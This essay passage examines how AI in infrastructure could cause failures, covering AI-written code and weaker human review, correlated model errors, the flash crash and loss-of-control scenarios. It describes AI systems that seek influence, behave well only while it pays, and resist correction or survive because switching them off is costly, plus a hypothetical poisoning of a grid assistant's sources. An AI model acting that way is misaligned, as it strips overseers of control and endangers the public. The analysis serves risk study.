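Another objection is that a capable machine does not need goals of its own to cause a catastrophe, because people can supply them. A government or a terrorist group could use a system that was very good at hacking but never made its own plans. The people would choose the targets, decide when to act and keep the operation secret. If such systems arrive before agents that can do all of this alone, judging the danger by Carlsmith's three conditions could make it seem further away than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat harmful human use as a separate route to catastrophe, and note that it may begin with a system working as intended.

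This is a strong objection to any claim that only misaligned agents are dangerous, but a weaker objection to the distinction between a failure that resists repair and one that doesn't. In the terrorist case, the people still provide planning and strategic awareness. Together with their machine, they can search for the dangerous pair of lines, hide from investigators and respond to a defence.

Defenders have some advantages when people direct such a system. Those people have to communicate and obtain equipment, which leaves traces, and they can supervise only a limited number of machines at once. Police and courts also know how to deal with people. These advantages would shrink as the machines needed less direction.

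An AI agent can also cause harm that neither it nor any person intended. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, causing a catastrophic loss of data. They propose preventing any company from gaining so much control. If the agent did not resist correction, engineers could withdraw the system and start restoring the data. The incident would then be much closer to the CrowdStrike failure than to Carlsmith's scenario, even though an AI agent caused it.

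In telling the two dangers apart, it matters more whether a person or machine is working against the repair than whether AI is involved. Responders may not know at first if they face such opposition. During the ground stop of November 2026, for example, American officials had to consider a cyberattack and a rogue AI system before they traced the problem to a contractor's installation.

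## What changes when infrastructure is built and run by AI?

Programmers now use AI to write much of the software that other services run on, and grid and railway operators are starting to try it in their control rooms. This could make infrastructure harder to understand and more likely to fail all at once, even if every AI system involved is harmless. It could also put an AI agent with its own goals inside systems that people can't easily do without.

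### What does AI do in control rooms today?

AI in infrastructure mostly forecasts, inspects and advises. Britain's electricity system operator uses machine learning to predict solar output, and Alaska Airlines' dispatchers have planned routes with an AI program since 2021. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes drones and robots that check power lines, pipelines and offshore wind farms for damage. People usually have time to catch mistakes made by these tools.

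In September 2025, people still made the minute-to-minute decisions, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include staff of European grid, rail and air traffic organisations. When a power line was close to overloading, engineers thought of remedies from experience and tested them in a simulator. They had few tools that recommended an action. In air traffic control, supervisors decided when to split a busy block of airspace or merge two quiet ones, using information scattered across several systems.

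Mussi and colleagues describe proposed AI assistants for power grid operators and air traffic controllers. The grid assistant would suggest ways to relieve an overloaded line and learn from the operators' responses. The air traffic assistant would predict when a block of airspace needed splitting, and either recommend the split or make it automatically. There is no public sign that any national grid or air traffic service had given an AI model final control by 2026.

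Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching supervision to the task. They accept full automation for tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. They want a supervisor who can override the system during steady operation, and a person to approve each important step when restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits. This is sensible, but it leaves the supervisor with the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about.

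### Does anyone read the code?

AI-written software has spread quickly. According to Pichai's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code, which engineers approved. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share was 25 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts that company's share above 80 per cent in May 2026. These are the companies' own figures, and both companies sell AI coding tools. Fortune (2026) cites a lower outside estimate from a study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29 per cent of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

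People can read this code, unlike the billions of numbers inside a trained model, so how opaque it becomes depends on whether they read it. At most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main program. The review catches mistakes, and it means at least two people know what the change does.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

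The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while its number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on about 39 per cent of pull requests at first and 21 per cent later, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

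He and colleagues found no clear harm. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture undiscovered faults, outages, or code that is hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unlimited access to AI tools.

Open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and other large organisations. On changes that showed signs of AI use, reviewers in June 2026 wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. On other changes they wrote 46 per cent as many, though this group probably contains a lot of undetected AI code. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers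 understand less, since the code may have improved, but some programmers say they have mostly stopped reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

When AI writes a program that no person understands, the situation resembles lost knowledge, except that nobody ever had the knowledge. If the program fails at night, the engineer on call has no human author to phone. Asking an AI model to explain the program may work very well, and could even be quicker than waking a colleague, as long as the model is available and its explanation is right.

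Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as a student defends a thesis. The team would have to explain the design and what the code does, but not why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. A power company could do the same with its control software. But a company racing its competitors would have a reason to make the audits easy to pass.

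### What if everyone uses the same model?

Hospitals, banks and water companies may come to rely on the same few AI models. A flaw in one model could then affect all its users at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that shared AI components can create this kind of common weakness in otherwise unrelated organisations.

In one hypothetical case, a grid company's operators use an AI assistant to diagnose faults. The assistant draws on manuals, incident records and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation, and a rushed operator accepts it. Other tools may reuse the same wrong information and delay the recovery. If a dozen grid companies used the same assistant, they could all get the same bad advice at the same time.

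Buying from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Knight and Leveson found much the same with student programmers.

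Shared errors matter a lot when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model writes a serious flaw into one change in 100, and a reviewing model misses a tenth of all flaws at random. Then one in every 1,000 changes is flawed and gets through. If half the flaws come from blind spots both models share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so about 5.5 in every 1,000 do. The test questions in Kim's study were not control-room decisions, so nobody knows the real figure for a grid or a water company.

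A shared model also has advantages, since it may be better than anything a small company could build, and its developer can correct a flaw for everyone at once. But companies that each choose the best model for themselves may end up worse off as a group. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this with a mathematical model of hiring. Each employer could gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm that its rivals also used, but the employers could do worse overall than if they had judged candidates independently.

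Rival AI services can also depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, interrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. An engineer who needed one of them to understand unfamiliar code could not simply have switched to the other.

### When automated systems react to one another

Automated systems can cause a failure together even if each one does what its designer intended. A well-documented case is the "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, which the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in a joint report that September. The programs involved followed fairly simple rules and were not AI in today's sense.

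At 2.32 pm, a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of big American companies. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

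All this trading made the investor's program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders tripled that volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program would try to sell 5,400, even though there were no more real buyers.

At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had paused because prices were moving so strangely, which was a reasonable precaution for each firm but left hardly any buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm.

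The causes are still disputed, even though investigators had records of the trades. The exchange that handled the futures objected to the report's emphasis on one seller. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

The five-second pause worked because a market can stop without hurting anyone, but a power grid can't, and its customers are becoming more automated. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses hypothetical scenarios to explore possible failures, including one in which AI agents that trade electricity follow one another. Suppose 100,000 homes let software charge their cars when power is cheap. If every 7-kilowatt charger responds to the same fall in price, demand jumps by 700 MW,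 the price rises, and the chargers may all switch off again. The British government foresaw this problem and requires home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional series of failures in July 2028. A minor bug disables a big internet provider, and its customers' AI agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. The agents at those companies treat the rush as a possible cyberattack and lock new customers out. Other businesses start up their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power companies' agents to impose blackouts. Millions of driverless cars then stop in the road and block ambulances.

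Some of these steps are unlikely. Moving computing work between buildings, for example, would probably not use enough extra electricity to cause widespread blackouts. But others have happened. Amazon's automatic health checks took working equipment out of service during an outage in October 2025, and protective systems at the data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid.

### Why a useful system is hard to switch off

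The simplest response to an AI system that misbehaves is to switch it off, but that gets more expensive as people come to rely on it. Suppose a dangerous system would do £100 million of harm if left on. At first, switching it off costs £1 million, because the staff can do its work by hand. The owners should switch it off if they think there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Ten years later the staff have retired, and switching it off would cost £50 million. Now it makes financial sense only if the chance is above 50 per cent, so the owners need much stronger evidence to act, even though the system is just as dangerous as before.

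Something like this can happen with ordinary software. The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches, in cases that relied on its figures. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, partly because its plan to build a replacement had run late and far over budget. Another obstacle was that its managers had denied for years that the system was at fault.

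Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also worry about AI becoming entrenched, though mainly because it could harm the environment. The problem is more serious if the system is an agent with its own goals. Such an agent might not need to hide, copy itself or resist being switched off. If switching it off also stopped the water supply, people might hesitate long enough for it to survive.

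Owners can reduce the risk of depending on an AI system by practising without it and deciding early what it may do. Thapa and colleagues recommend much the same limits as Narayanan and Kapoor, along with human approval for important actions.

### Could people lose control without noticing?

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways a society that relied on AI might gradually lose control of its future. In one, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure, which may not be what they want. For instance, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems come to run companies and governments, people find it harder to notice problems or change course.

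In the other scenario, some AI systems learn to seek influence because it helped them succeed in training. They behave well as long as that is the best way to keep their influence. Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover from what he called a "correlated automation failure". A war or a natural disaster then causes a few systems to fail, which puts others in unfamiliar conditions and makes them fail too. At that point the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. The failures start to spread as they would in an ordinary infrastructure cascade, but responders end up also having to deal with AI systems that are working against them.

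The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano was describing a familiar problem, in which someone hires an agent whose interests differ from their own. Economists have studied it at length, and Hanson saw nothing in their work to suggest that it becomes disastrous when the agent is much smarter than the employer. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and found that it didn't settle the matter, because economists' models rarely include agents far more capable than their employers and usually assume that someone can enforce the contract.

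In 2021 the researcher Andrew Critch argued that the outcome might be the same whichever agents are involved, and called this a "robust agent-agnostic process". In his story, companies automate their management one by one because those that keep human managers lose business. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and grow ever faster, until they use up things people need to live, such as farmland and clean water. If someone shut one company down, a competitor would take its place.

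Christiano replied that if the companies' AI systems really served their owners, the systems would warn the owners of the danger and help them agree to stop, so the story seemed to require systems with the wrong goals. Critch thought people could still fail to agree even with good advice. This has happened with climate change, on which governments have had good advice for decades.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, leaders would have less reason to care what people wanted, and voters and consumers would have less power to demand it. Some political scientists think oil wealth has a similar effect, because a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers, though others dispute the evidence.

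One objection is that people would still own the machines and could vote to share the profits. Kulveit replied later in 2025 that such answers often just move the problem elsewhere. People who worry about the economy expect the government to protect them, but the government may be coming to depend less on its citizens at the same time. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the safeguards could fail together. People have also often won rights from governments that depended little on them. No country has yet come close to testing the argument.

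### Could AI make systems easier to understand?

AI might also make systems easier to understand, especially where knowledge of how they work has been lost. Morgan Stanley, an American bank, built a tool that turns old code into plain English descriptions, which programmers then use to write a modern version. The bank said in 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code in about five months and saved 280,000 hours of work. Many programmers also use AI when they review one another's changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used it to understand a change or guide their review.

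Old systems may benefit less from AI than new ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by only 12 per cent, which could easily have been chance. These figures measure output rather than understanding, but they are relevant here because most infrastructure runs on old code.

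AI is useful for finding faults. Anthropic checked the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and concluded that an automatic AI review would have caught only about a third of them in advance, though this was the company's own test of its own product. A contest for AI systems that repair software, run by the American military research agency DARPA, provides independent evidence. In the final, held in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws.

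Anthropic says that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within a few weeks, and that the difficulty is now repairing flaws fast enough rather than finding them. Attackers can search with similar tools, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. Grid and water companies may be slow to repair flaws because they can seldom stop their equipment to install an update.

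Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, could help more in the long run. In 2009, a team in Australia did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, which is far too much work for most software. If AI could write such proofs with little human effort, engineers would not have to trust the AI, because a small, well-tested program can check every step. They would still have to get the specification right. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, so a proof would not have prevented the loss of the spacecraft.
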